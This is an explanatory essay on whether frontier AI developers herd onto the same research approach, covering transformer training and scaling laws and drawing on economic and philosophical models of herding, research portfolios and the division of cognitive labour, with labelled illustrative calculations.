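# Research herding among frontier AI developers

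## What does it mean for AI developers to search as one?

Research herding means choosing a research project because others have chosen it, or because rewards favour the crowded choice, rather than on one's own evidence. The question arises in artificial intelligence (AI) because the frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, have mostly made the same technical choices. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek all build their main models on the transformer, a neural network design. They train it first on a very large body of data and then by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and reward. Although the companies compete hard for customers, staff and capital, they may not search for better methods as six independent teams would, since six teams that run the same experiment learn about as much as one.

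### How developers make a frontier model

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, with an adjustable number, called a weight, on each connection between them. Programmers show the network examples rather than writing the rules that turn a question into an answer. A training algorithm changes the weights slightly after each error. Researchers call this deep learning.

Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in 2017. The network reads text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its distinctive part is attention, which calculates how much every earlier token matters to each token. In "the kettle stood on the stove until it whistled", attention lets the network link "it" to the kettle. Most state-of-the-art general-purpose models now use this design, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts. The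 transformer is one of several kinds of sequence model, a model that processes ordered data such as text.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model works through a vast quantity of text and predicts the next token at each point, and the algorithm corrects the weights when the prediction is off. To predict well across web pages, code and mathematics, the model has to learn a good deal of grammar, fact and method. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The leading companies disclose few details, but the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released the data, code and intermediate versions of six models with its report, *K2-Horizon* (2026). The largest of the six trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then on another 1.9 trillion that were more carefully chosen. Pretraining used most of the computing.

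In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a check scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The check may be a person's preference between answers or an automatic test, such as whether a program gives the right output. The K2 Team trained five copies of its largest model this way, including one on search and another on scientific reasoning. It then merged their weights into one model and fixed the remaining faults with worked demonstrations. Tasks have grown longer, and *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on reinforcement learning software, describes models that act over many turns, use tools and operate in an outside environment.

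Effort has moved towards this later stage. The *International AI Safety Report* attributes recent gains increasingly to training after pretraining and to extra computing at the time of use. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that companies now spend more computing on reinforcement learning than on pretraining. The only source he gave was what people say on Twitter.

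Investors could put money into pretraining with some confidence because of the scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations spent on training). The usual form is a power law:

L = a × C^(−b)

Here L is the error in predicting the next token, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit on smaller models. If b were 0.05, for example, ten times the compute would cut the error by about 11%, and another tenfold increase would cut the remaining error by 11% again. These gains are small, but the curve is smooth, so a developer can forecast a large model's error before paying to train it. The K2 Team found a similar regularity in four of its models, which spanned nearly a factor of ten in size and followed almost identical error curves after normalisation. Lower prediction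 error does not reliably make a model proportionally more useful. Even so, as Sutskever put it, scaling gave companies "a very low-risk way of investing your resources", and a research manager can seldom promise that of an untried idea.

### Paradigm, recipe and product

Two developers can be alike in some ways and different in others, so it helps to compare their paradigms, training recipes and product strategies separately.

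A paradigm is the set of architecture, training method and success measure that a research community takes for granted. The current one consists of transformers, pretraining followed by reinforcement learning, and scores on standard tests, or benchmarks. AI has had other paradigms. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article in the publication Transformer, goes back to the perceptron, a brain-inspired learning algorithm that Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s. By 1971 most of the field had moved from that line of work to hand-written rules, but today's language models descend from the earlier work.

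The training recipe is the choices a developer makes within a paradigm, such as the number of layers, the mix of data, and the order and length of the training stages. Developers sometimes copy these choices directly. The K2 Team took the number of layers, their width and the attention settings for three of its models from Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. It based two others on a DeepSeek design for mixture of experts, in which the network activates only part of its weights for each token. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on another openly released model, calls mixture of experts a central strategy and describes a very similar sequence of stages.

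The recipes differ in their details. The K2 Team devised a new variant of attention for one model and pretrained with about ten trillion tokens of synthetic text, while Instella-MoE's developers used AMD chips and added a stage that trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Neither group is a frontier developer. Similarity at this level is harder to establish among frontier developers because, as the *International AI Safety Report* notes, outsiders know little about how companies build the most advanced models.

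Product strategy covers what a company sells, to whom and when. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Companies can sell quite different products that rest on nearly the same methods, so a difference in business plan does not by itself show a difference in method. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had no product at the time of Sutskever's interview. He said its default plan was to work on a very powerful system away from day-to-day market competition, though the plan might change.

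The number of independent searchers depends on the level at which they are counted. If five companies each test a different way to adjust attention and none tests a replacement for the transformer, there are five searchers for attention adjustments and none for replacements.

### Herding and monoculture

In a monoculture, nearly all effort goes to one approach, and herding is one possible cause. If five developers each compare the transformer with two alternatives on their own data, and each finds the transformer better, the result is a monoculture without herding. Herding could produce the same monoculture if one developer ran the comparison and the other four copied its choice, or if four privately preferred an alternative but expected investors to punish them for failing alone. Economists have formal models of both kinds of herding. The five companies would look the same from outside in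 all three cases.

Financial traders may cluster because they are all reacting to the same public announcement. As the New York Fed (2015) explained in a post on herd behaviour, a statistical record of clustered trades cannot separate this "spurious" herding from the true kind. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026), a paper on how people search with AI assistance, makes the general point that "low diversity is not itself a diagnosis." A more telling sign, according to the paper, is a fall in novelty while important uncertainty remains. For AI developers, this means asking whether the neglected methods are still open questions or whether someone has already tested them fairly and found them worse.

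Sutskever's history of the field includes both explanations. He said that once scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room", companies all began to do the same thing, and there are now more companies than ideas. The scaling results were real evidence, and a developer could follow them without looking at its rivals. But scaling also offered the comfort of a low-risk investment, which rewarded developers for choosing what others chose. Sutskever has a stake in this diagnosis, since his company has raised $3 billion and presents itself as doing something different.

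The word "monoculture" can mislead because it is also used for shared tools, not just shared research. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised "algorithmic monoculture" in 2021 to describe decision-makers who all rely on one scoring rule and therefore make the same mistakes, as employers might when they screen applicants with the same program. One result from the work on shared tools also applies to research. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) contains an argument that a single system can choose as accurately as many separate ones, or more accurately, if it pools many independent estimates. Calling a field a monoculture therefore doesn't establish whether its concentration is a mistake.

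### Counting the searchers

The effective number of searchers is the number of fully independent searchers that would have the same chance of finding a new method as the real, correlated group. Let p be the chance that one searcher succeeds alone, and G the chance that at least one member of the group succeeds. The effective number n then solves 1 − (1 − p)^n = G, which gives

n = ln(1 − G) / ln(1 − p)

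In an invented example, five developers each have a 10% chance of finding some new method. If they work independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the group succeeds 41% of the time. If all five run the same project, they succeed or fail together, and the group's chance is 10%. An observer who cannot tell which case is real and considers both equally likely would put the group's chance at the average of the two, about 25%. By the formula, that is equivalent to 2.8 independent searchers.

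| Five developers, each with a 10% chance (illustration) | Group's chance | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 41% | 5 |
| Each copies a common source with probability one half | 30% | 3.4 |
| Even chance of all independent or all on one project | 25% | 2.8 |
| All on one project | 10% | 1 |

The second row takes its set-up from *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (Nakajima, 2026), a preprint that includes a closely related number. In Nakajima's model, each searcher either follows a private clue or copies a common one, and all the copiers together count as a single channel. If all eight searchers copy, they count as one. The two middle rows both describe developers who are in some sense half alike, but their results differ because a few developers usually stay outside the crowd in the copying row, while in the row below it there is an even chance that none do. The number therefore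 depends on how the similarity is distributed as well as on how similar the developers are.

The calculation holds each developer's own chance at 10%, but shared knowledge might raise it. Nakajima's main example has eight searchers, sixteen boxes and one prize, with private clues that are right 20% of the time. If the searchers follow their own clues, the group finds the prize in 83% of cases. If they pool the clues and all open the most likely box, each searcher's chance rises from 20% to 38%, but the group's chance falls from 83% to 38%. The gap closes when evidence about the leading candidate is abundant. In the five-developer example, a single shared project would need a 41% chance of success to match five independent projects at 10% each.

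Researchers have measured a related quantity for AI models, though not for AI research. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers the same language questions. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. This figure can't be applied to discovery, because effective votes measure how well errors cancel when a panel decides by majority, while effective searchers measure the chance that at least one succeeds. By Kohli's formula, the invented group with 2.8 effective searchers would have only 1.7 effective votes. Developers can also pursue different research even when their models make the same mistakes.

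The effective number affects when an advance arrives and who has it. If the 10% is each developer's chance of finding the method in any one year, and no one copies it afterward, five independent developers have a 93% chance that at least one finds it within five years and a 68% chance that at least two do. Five developers on one shared project have a 41% chance of finding it in that time, but if they do, all five get it at once. The 41% assumes that the shared project could lead to the method. If it could not, more years of the same work would not help, and anyone who found the method would be outside this group. Governments and safety researchers who watch only the known companies and methods would then have little warning.

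## Why would rivals choose the same research project?

Rivals can end up pursuing the same project even if each chooses sensibly for itself. If a firm follows a rival because it takes the rival's choice as evidence that the project is promising, publishing more test results would weaken the herding. It would do much less if the firm joined the crowded project because that project is more profitable or less risky for it.

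### Copying as a way to learn

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, studied people who decide one after another, each seeing what earlier people chose. It is rational for them to consider those choices, since the earlier people may have known something useful. But Banerjee showed that people who reason this way end up copying others instead of using their own information, and that the outcome is inefficient. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) analysed the same pattern in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. They use the term "informational cascade" for a situation in which a person who has seen earlier choices does best to follow them, regardless of her own information.

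An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. One of two methods, A or B, is better, and at first nobody has a reason to favour either. Research directors at different companies choose in turn. Each runs a private test that points to the better method two times in three, and each sees the earlier directors' choices but not their test results. A director whose evidence is evenly balanced goes with her own test.

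Suppose the first director follows her test and picks A. If the second director's test also points to A, she picks A. If it points to B, the two tests cancel out, so she follows her own and picks B. Either way, her choice reveals her test result. Now suppose both have picked A and the third director's test points to B. Her result cancels one of the two earlier ones, leaving one in favor of A, so A is still right two times in three and she picks it. She would have picked A with the opposite result too, so the fourth director learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was, as is every director after that.

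The first two tests are both wrong one time in nine and both right four times in nine. Otherwise they disagree and cancel out, and the next pair starts over. A herd eventually forms, and one time in five it forms on the worse method. If 99 directors pooled their tests and followed the majority, they would choose the worse method less than once in a thousand times.

The loss of accuracy is much smaller when only a few directors are choosing. The fifth director to choose is right about 77% of the time, compared with 79% if all five had pooled their tests. A cascade confined to a few frontier developers would therefore reduce their accuracy only slightly, but make their projects less varied. The loss of accuracy would be greater among the many smaller companies and academic groups that take their cues from the leaders.

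Bikhchandani and colleagues argued that cascades also explain why mass behaviour is fragile. In the example, the herd's choice is based on only two tests, however many directors have joined it. Someone could therefore disrupt it by publishing one more test that favours B, even if that test is no more reliable than the private ones. The next director whose own test favours B would then find the evidence balanced and break away.

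The cascade model fits AI developers well in one respect, since they see what their rivals release but hear much less about their rivals' failed experiments. Its assumption of a single, all-or-nothing choice fits badly, because a developer returns to the question with each new AI model and can put 5% of its computing into an alternative. Developers also have far better evidence about transformers than a test that is wrong one time in three, so the transformer's popularity among them can hardly be a pure cascade by now. The cascade model is more plausible for a method that nobody has tried at full size. Each company then has only weak evidence of its own and the observation that no rival uses the method, and the rivals may be reasoning in the same way.

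### Failing in company

Managers may also copy one another to protect their reputations, as in a 1990 model by the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein. In their model, some managers are able and others are not, but nobody knows which, including the managers. The able ones pick up real information about an investment, so they tend to agree with one another, even when they are all unlucky. Observers therefore judge a manager both on whether the investment worked and on whether she chose as others did. *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2001) reviews this mechanism alongside cascades.

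In an illustration with invented numbers, half of all managers are able. Able managers receive the same hint, which is right two times in three, while the others receive hints no better than a coin toss and cannot tell the difference. Two managers each follow their hint. Investors then see both choices, learn which method was right, and work out the chance that the second manager is able.

| The second manager's choice (illustration) | Same as the first manager's | Different from the first manager's |
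|---|---|---|
| Right | 63% | 44% |
| Wrong | 55% | 22% |

A manager who is wrong along with the other manager ends up with a better reputation than one who is right alone. Able managers never disagree in this example, so a disagreement proves that at least one of the two is not able and makes both look worse. A second manager whose hint contradicts the first manager's choice therefore does better to ignore the hint and copy that choice, whatever happens later. This result depends on able managers making the same mistakes. If their hints were independent, a manager who chose wrongly would be judged 40% likely to be able whether or not the first manager had also been wrong, and copying would gain her nothing.

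The head of research at an AI company may well face similar pressure. The sums are large, and board members who cannot judge an architecture on its merits can check whether competitors use it. But several developers are run by founders whose reputations do not depend on one project. The model also leaves out the profit from being the only one to be right, which in AI could be enormous. Investors would hardly penalize the only company to find a better method. Reputational herding is probably stronger among team leaders, who have to defend failed projects to their superiors, than among the people at the top.

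### Splitting a prize

Firms can also choose the same project when there is no hidden information and they aren't worried about reputation. In another invented example, two firms compete for a prize of 1, and each can pursue only one method. Method A works with probability 0.5, and method B works, independently, with probability 0.3. If both firms succeed, they split the prize.

If both choose A, they succeed or fail together, and each expects half of 0.5, or 0.25. Suppose one firm switches to B. It succeeds 30% of the time. In half of those cases A has failed and the firm takes the whole prize, and in the other half it shares. Its expected prize is

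0.3 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.225

So both firms stay on A, and the field finds a working method 50% of the time, compared with 65% if they had split up. A firm that switched to B would lose 0.025, while its rival would gain 0.175 because it would sometimes be the only one to succeed. A firm would benefit from switching only if B's chance of success were above one third.

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, proved a more general result for two firms. Each firm picks a project from a line. The closer together the projects are, the more correlated their results are. Projects further from the middle cost more, on the reasoning that unusual research is expensive. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, and the winning firm collects that benefit in full. Even so, the firms choose projects that are too similar. A firm that moves away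 from its rival makes it more likely that the rival succeeds where the firm fails, which benefits society but not the firm. They reached the same conclusion for projects that simply succeed or fail, even if the winner captures only part of the benefit.

*Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (Bhattacharya and Mookherjee, 1986) had already shown that neither firms nor society prefers similar projects for their own sake. Dasgupta and Maskin's firms would move to opposite ends of the line if moving apart cost nothing. In the prize example, if B also had a 50% chance of success, a firm that switched to it would expect 0.375 instead of 0.25, so it would switch. Firms crowd together only when the neglected project is more expensive or less promising, as rivals to an established method usually are.

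Dasgupta and Maskin also found that a race can make firms spend too much and, in a large class of cases, take too much risk. Rivals' projects can be both similar and risky. For example, a contest to build ever larger versions of one kind of model would be costly, risky and uniform.

It is harder to say whether real markets produce too much similarity. Historians of science have long noticed that several people often make the same discovery independently. Dasgupta and Maskin pointed out that such cases do not show that competition is to blame, since parallel attempts are worth some duplication. The question is whether there is too much duplication on average.

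### More rivals, more variety?

Dasgupta and Maskin assumed two firms and a winner who takes everything. AI has more than two frontier developers, and several of them earn large revenues at once. The number of firms matters a great deal in the prize example. With five firms on A, each expects 0.10, and a firm that switches to B expects 0.18. One firm leaves. After that, a second would lose by following it, so four stay on A, one works on B, and the field succeeds 65% of the time. In general, if A works with probability a and n firms are all pursuing it, the first firm leaves when B's odds exceed

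a / (a + n(1 − a))

The result changes again if a firm that fails while a rival succeeds also loses half the value of the prize because customers and staff leave. A firm on B suffers this loss whenever A works and B does not, while a firm on the same method as everyone else never does.

| Number of firms, A at 50% (illustration) | Odds B needs, prize only | Odds B needs if falling behind costs half the prize |
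|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 45% |
| 5 | 17% | 41% |

With this loss, even five firms all stay on A when B has a 30% chance of success. It is hard to know how large the loss is for a frontier developer. If developers can copy a rival's advance within months, falling behind hurts them less, but being first also benefits them less, which weakens the reason to try B.

*The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) is the main contrast to the crowding results. It finds that more intense competition increases the variety of projects that firms develop and reduces duplication, whereas a merger reduces both. *Research Joint Ventures* (Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler, 2024) builds on that work with a model of two firms. Exactly one project in a continuous range leads to the innovation. Nobody knows which, and all are equally likely, though some cost more than others. Each firm funds as many projects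 as it likes, and a firm escapes the competition if it is the only one to succeed.

Brunner and colleagues also studied joint ventures, in which the two firms pool their research and avoid paying twice for the same project. A joint venture can raise the chance of an innovation when competition between the firms' products is weak, or when borrowing is so expensive that the savings go into further projects. If competition is strong and borrowing is cheap, the joint venture explores less than the two firms would separately.

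In this framework a firm can fund several projects, whereas each firm in the prize example had to choose one. Large AI developers do fund many small projects at once, so the assumption fits them at that scale. It fits full-size training less well, because the expense limits a company to a few attempts. The assumption that every project is equally likely to be the right one also fits badly, because the transformer has a much longer record than its challengers. Letina's result therefore gives a reason to expect variety in early, cheap research, but less so once one method is clearly ahead.

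### Crowding into the hottest problems

The firms so far have chosen between methods for reaching the same goal. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) instead models how researchers divide themselves among different problems. The model has a fixed number of researchers and a set of open problems, each with a known value. The researchers on a problem share its expected value equally, and each extra researcher raises the chance of a solution by less than the one before. Researchers move until every problem that attracts anyone offers the same expected value per researcher. A newcomer to a crowded problem then receives more than she adds, because part of her share comes at the expense of those already there. Under the standard assumptions about patent races, this leaves too many researchers on high-return problems and too few on the rest.

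Hopenhayn and Squintani give an example with two researchers, two rounds, and problems worth 3 and 1. In each round, a researcher working alone solves a problem with probability 3/8, and two working together solve it with probability 1/2. By their formulas, the expected total value is 2.55 if the researchers split up in the first round and 2.50 if both work on the more valuable problem. But a researcher who moves to the lesser problem expects only 0.90, compared with 1.25 for staying, so both choose the more valuable problem.

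The loss here is only 2%, but Hopenhayn and Squintani calculated a loss of up to about 20% in a larger version where nobody can change problems. They argue that losses can be far larger when researchers do switch, because each success forces everyone else on that problem to incur switching costs, and because competing researchers have no reason to save a valuable problem for later, even though it would keep its value.

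In this model, a "hot" problem has a high expected return for each researcher, so an easy, minor improvement can be hotter than a hard, very valuable one. Patents do not correct the crowding because nobody owns a problem until someone has solved it. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidies for less profitable lines of research.

The assumption of a fixed number of researchers fits AI fairly well in the short run, since experienced people are scarce and can move between topics. The assumption of many tiny, independent competitors is less realistic, because a large developer that assigns a second team to a problem takes much of the reward from its own first team and so has a reason to hold back. Hopenhayn and Squintani also leave out different approaches to the same problem, so their result could help explain why many companies work on coding assistants at once, but not why they all build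 them on transformers.

### Research that pays later

In a 2017 paper, Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus studied research in which discoveries build on one another. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos apply this work to AI in *A narrowing of AI research?* (2022). They summarise its result as firms racing for the lines of research with the best short-term benefits and neglecting alternatives with larger long-term ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a quick project pays a firm 1 this year, while a slower one pays nothing this year but opens up further work worth 1.8 next year. If a rival can exploit that opening equally well, the firm that did the groundwork gets only 0.9, so it chooses the quick project.

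Hopenhayn and Squintani note that Bryan and Lemus demonstrate their distortions in a model where researchers switch lines freely and never duplicate each other's work. In that model, everyone should work on the most valuable line first and then move on together, so concentration is harmless and the mistake is working on the lines in the wrong order. AI developers do duplicate work, and moving a team to an unfamiliar architecture is expensive. Their behavior is better explained by the idea that rivals share the benefits of a pioneer's work, particularly when the pioneer publishes.

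Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, worked out a related argument in more detail. He started from the car industry, which until the 2000s put almost all its research into petrol vehicles, even though many people expected a large future market for alternatives. In the simple version of his model in *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2012), a scientist divides her time between a technology already on sale and an alternative that may replace it in the next period. An improvement to the current technology earns money at once. An improvement to the alternative earns nothing until the replacement happens, and by then another scientist has probably produced something better. Improvements to the current technology can also be superseded, but they will already have earned something.

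The calculation below uses Acemoglu's conditions with invented numbers. The alternative has an even chance of replacing the current technology, each improvement adds 20% to quality, and the chance of making an improvement is the square root of the share of time spent on it. "Best for society" means the division of time that gives the greatest total output.

| Chance that others improve on the work before the next period (illustration) | Time the scientist spends on the alternative | Time that is best for society |
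|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 11% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 12% |

When rivals move faster, a scientist almost abandons the alternative technology. Society would want slightly more work on it, because later improvements build on her work whoever makes them. In Acemoglu's full model, scientists with the same abilities and aims may all work on the current technology and none on its successor. Neglecting the successor is a mistake only if technologies are replaced often enough.

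Much of this describes AI developers. They earn their money from products built on transformers, and rivals quickly improve on what they publish. But Acemoglu treats the replacement as an outside event, like a change in consumer tastes, whereas a better architecture could replace the transformer by outperforming it. Its inventor would then not have to wait to be paid, so the argument applies best to methods that need years of further work before they can compete. Acemoglu's scientists also lose their income as soon as someone improves on their patented work, while an AI company can keep a method secret for a time.

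Acemoglu cautions that even several cases in which more varied research would have produced better results would not show that it was the better choice beforehand. If another design overtakes the transformer, that alone will not prove that the companies were wrong to neglect it.

Acemoglu also identified a partial remedy. Some scientists are better suited to the neglected technology, more optimistic about it, or prefer working on it. If their abilities vary enough, a few of them find the alternative worth pursuing, and the economy grows faster. The gain is assured only while few of them move, because too many departures would slow progress on the current technology. But a profit-maximising employer would want these scientists back on the current technology, which he saw as a possible justification for universities and independent research laboratories. In AI, a dissenting researcher may also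 be able to raise money for a neolab, a start-up that investors fund to do research before it has a product.

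## When is it better for everyone to pursue the same approach?

Private incentives can push rival companies onto the same project, but a planner who cared only about progress would also send every team to one approach if the case for it were strong enough or if the work needed all of them. Decades before the current AI companies existed, philosophers of science were asking when everyone should pursue the same approach.

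### How many should work on the weaker method?

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) begins with eighteenth-century chemists choosing between Lavoisier's new chemistry and the theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. Suppose that one morning the evidence favours phlogiston by 51 to 49, and that an experiment at noon reverses the figures. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, they all work on phlogiston until noon and then switch to Lavoisier's theory. Each chemist has reasoned well, but Kitcher thought that such a community would be badly run.

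He made the point exact with two methods for working out the structure of a molecule, assuming for simplicity that at most one of them can succeed. The chance that a method delivers the answer rises with the number of people who use it, n, but each newcomer adds less than the last:

chance = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the method's ceiling, the chance it would have with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly it responds to more people. If there are N researchers and the two ceilings are p₁ and p₂, with p₁ the higher, the best number to put on the better method is

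n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

If this comes to N or more, everyone should use the better method.

In an invented example, ten researchers choose between method A, whose chance of success can reach at most 50%, and method B, whose maximum is 30%. The parameter k sets how quickly each method approaches its maximum as more researchers work on it. If k is 0.2, the best split is six on A and four on B, which gives a 51% chance of success, compared with 43% if all ten use A. If k is 0.05, all ten should use A. Ten people are too few to bring A close to its maximum, so moving one of them to B would lower the overall chance of success.

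Confidence matters too. For two rival theories, exactly one of which is true, Kitcher compared the value of putting everyone on the likelier theory with the value of splitting up. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that each is true. Let u₁ be the gain if everyone works on the true theory, and also the loss if everyone works on the false one. Let u₂ be the smaller gain from settling the question after a split, and p the chance that a true theory overcomes its current problems when enough people work on it. With enough people to give both theories a proper trial, splitting is better when

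p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

If p is 80% and u₂ is half of u₁, the community should split as long as the leading theory is less than 70% likely to be true. Above that, it should concentrate.

### When researchers learn from one another

Kitcher's researchers already know how promising each method is, but in the simulations of Zollman (2007) they have to find out. In a medical version of the set-up, doctors know that an old drug works half the time but are unsure whether a new one works slightly more or slightly less often. Each doctor prescribes the drug she currently thinks is better, then revises her opinion based on her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from. Only doctors who prescribe the new drug produce evidence about it. If the new drug is better but an unlucky run of results persuades all of them to give it up, they get no more evidence about it and never discover their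 mistake.

Zollman compared groups in which everyone saw all the results with groups arranged in a ring, where each member heard from only two others. The fully connected groups agreed sooner, but the rings were more often right. In a ring, misleading results about a new drug reach only a few people at once, and others keep testing the drug in the meantime.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's simulations over a much wider range of settings, at least 10,000 times for each, and found that the benefit of sharing less information usually disappears. This weakens the case that rival AI developers would search better by telling one another less. Zollman had set the new drug's success rate at 50.1%. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients each per round, the ring's advantage over the fully connected group fell below two percentage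 points when the rate was 51%, and it was gone at 52.5%. The advantage was also small in larger groups. With 100 doctors and a rate of 50.1%, the fully connected group settled on the better drug 99.1% of the time, after 20 rounds on average, while the ring always settled on it but took 1,977 rounds.

Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that less communication helps only when learning is hard because there are few researchers, little data and two options of nearly equal merit. Otherwise it slows everyone down. Even in the hard cases, they thought there were better remedies than ignoring good data. Some researchers can keep investigating the option that looks worse, or the community can demand more evidence before it drops an option.

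In a survey of the field in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) accepts that the value of diversity depends on how difficult the problem is. In several laboratory experiments, groups searching for a good solution sometimes did better when their members saw less of each other's work, because they tried more varied things. But keeping a community diverse delays agreement and can split it into hostile camps. It also has the incentive problem of any public good, since whoever explores the less promising option accepts worse odds of success and everyone else gets the information.

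Some researchers may not mind that drawback. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) simulated communities of "mavericks" and "followers". They found that the mavericks made the followers more productive, and that a mixture of the two was best in many research domains.

There are few frontier developers, which puts them nearer to the hard cases. But each runs many experiments and can test an unfashionable idea at small scale without giving up its main method. Rosenstock and colleagues warned that nobody has a good sense of which real communities match which settings of the model, and that applies to frontier developers too.

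### Sixteen boxes and eight searchers

In the game with eight searchers, sixteen boxes and clues that are right 20% of the time, the searchers follow either their private clues or a single pooled guess. Nakajima also studied versions in which the searchers compete for the prize or a coordinator assigns the boxes.

| How the eight searchers choose | Different boxes opened, on average | Chance that the group finds the prize |
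|---|---|---|
| Pool the clues, all open the likeliest box | 1 | 0.38 |
| Ignore the clues, a coordinator assigns eight different boxes | 8 | 0.50 |
| Pool the clues, each tries to win a share of the prize | 2.7 | 0.60 |
| Each follows a private clue | 6.2 | 0.83 |
| Pool the clues, a coordinator assigns the eight likeliest boxes | 8 | 0.86 |

The searchers who compete for a share of the prize all see the same odds, so they favour the same few boxes, though they spread out a little because a crowded box leaves each of them a smaller share. The coordinator does slightly better than searchers following private clues because when two clues point to the same box, she can send one of those searchers to a box that no clue pointed to. Partial conformity also reduces the chance of discovery. It falls from 83% to 79% if seven searchers follow their clues and the eighth opens the group's favourite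 box instead, because at least one clue already pointed to the favourite.

The advantage of private clues shrinks when the clues come from the same source. If each searcher has a 50% chance of repeating one shared clue, the group finds the prize 66% of the time. When that chance exceeds about 79%, the competitors do better than the clue-followers, because competition gives them a reason to avoid one another. That case may be more relevant to companies whose researchers read the same papers.

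Nakajima suggests rewarding a searcher for finding the right box only if no one else opens it. Under this rule, whenever each searcher settles on a definite box and none wants to switch, together they cover the eight most likely boxes. But AI companies earn their money from customers, who don't pay by that rule.

The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its only author, Nakajima, is an investor at Untapped Capital. The simplest figure is easy to check, since 1 − 0.8⁸ is about 0.83. It is much harder to judge how closely research resembles opening boxes, especially as each searcher gets only one attempt and opening a box takes no resources.

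The case against following the crowd also depends on evidence being scarce. If the game grows to 1,600 boxes and 800 searchers, and each clue is still right 20% of the time, about 160 clues name the right box, while the other 640 are spread across 1,599 wrong ones. Anyone who sees the pooled clues then knows where the prize is and loses nothing by following the crowd. But the clues might instead weaken as the boxes multiply, so that the right box attracts only about two clues however large the game becomes. Some wrong box will then collect more than that by luck, and the crowd's chance of being right falls towards zero. Nakajima puts frontier science and early-stage investing in this second group, but offers no data to support this.

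### When effort on one method adds up

A second searcher at the same box is useless in the box game, but a second engineer working on the same method may be very useful. Suppose ten improvements each cut the computing a method needs by 20%. If all ten apply to one method, they cut its needs about ninefold. If five apply to one method and five to an incompatible rival, each method's needs fall only about threefold. The real loss from splitting work between methods would be smaller, because some improvements, such as cleaner training data, help almost any architecture.

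Developers who use the same method can also use the same tools. The K2 Team could borrow settings from Alibaba's Qwen3 because both groups build transformers. Software written for one transformer needs little change to train another, and today's AI chips suit the design well. An unusual architecture has to be good enough to make up for losing much of this.

Then there are large fixed costs. A method may show what it can do only after someone has paid for a big model and solved the problems that appear at that size. Kitcher allowed for this with a second formula, in which progress is slow until a critical mass of people has gathered:

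chance = p × (3x² − 2x³)

Here x is the number of people on the method divided by the number it needs to reach its ceiling. Once x reaches 1, the chance stays at p. The table applies the formula to the same two methods as before, with ceilings of 50% and 30%.

| Share of the workforce that each method needs (illustration) | Best share to put on A | Chance of success with that share | Chance if everyone uses A |
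|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% to 70% | 80% | 50% |
| 70% | 58% | 66% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

When a method needs the entire workforce, the community should put everyone on the better method. This is probably the most convincing argument for concentration, and it could apply to AI if only a field-wide effort could bring any architecture to maturity. But the frontier developers do not pool their work. Six companies that each train a full-size transformer have paid the fixed cost six times. If one of them could afford a full-size trial of another architecture, the field is closer to the top row of the table, even though that company would be risking much of its own budget.

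A community of self-interested researchers can also fail to split between methods when it should. Suppose there are 1,000 researchers, each method needs 300, and everyone on the successful method has an equal chance of a prize. If all 1,000 work on method A, one researcher who leaves for method B cuts her chance of the prize about fiftyfold. If 58 leave together, they gain, and others then have reason to follow until 375 work on B. Kitcher concluded that laboratory directors who can move their whole staff make a community more flexible. The head of a large AI company has that power, whether or not the company has an incentive to use it.

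### How an inferior choice becomes permanent

The advantages of a common method can also trap people in a worse one, as the economist W. Brian Arthur showed in a 1989 paper on technologies with increasing returns to adoption, which improve as more people use them. Suppose the first project on method A is worth 10 and the first on method B is worth 5. Each project raises the value of the next one on the same method, by 1 for A and by 1.5 for B. Teams that choose one after another all pick A, because it is worth more to each of them at the time. After twenty projects, the next one on A is worth 30. If those twenty had gone to B, the next one on B would be worth 35, but a team that switches now gets only 5.

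Nobody in this example makes a mistake or needs to copy anyone. Arthur's main model adds chance by having adopters with different preferences arrive in random order. If several early arrivals happen to prefer technology A, it improves until it attracts even the people whom B would have suited better, and from then on everyone adopts A. An early accident can therefore decide the outcome permanently, and observers cannot tell from A's popularity whether it was the better choice.

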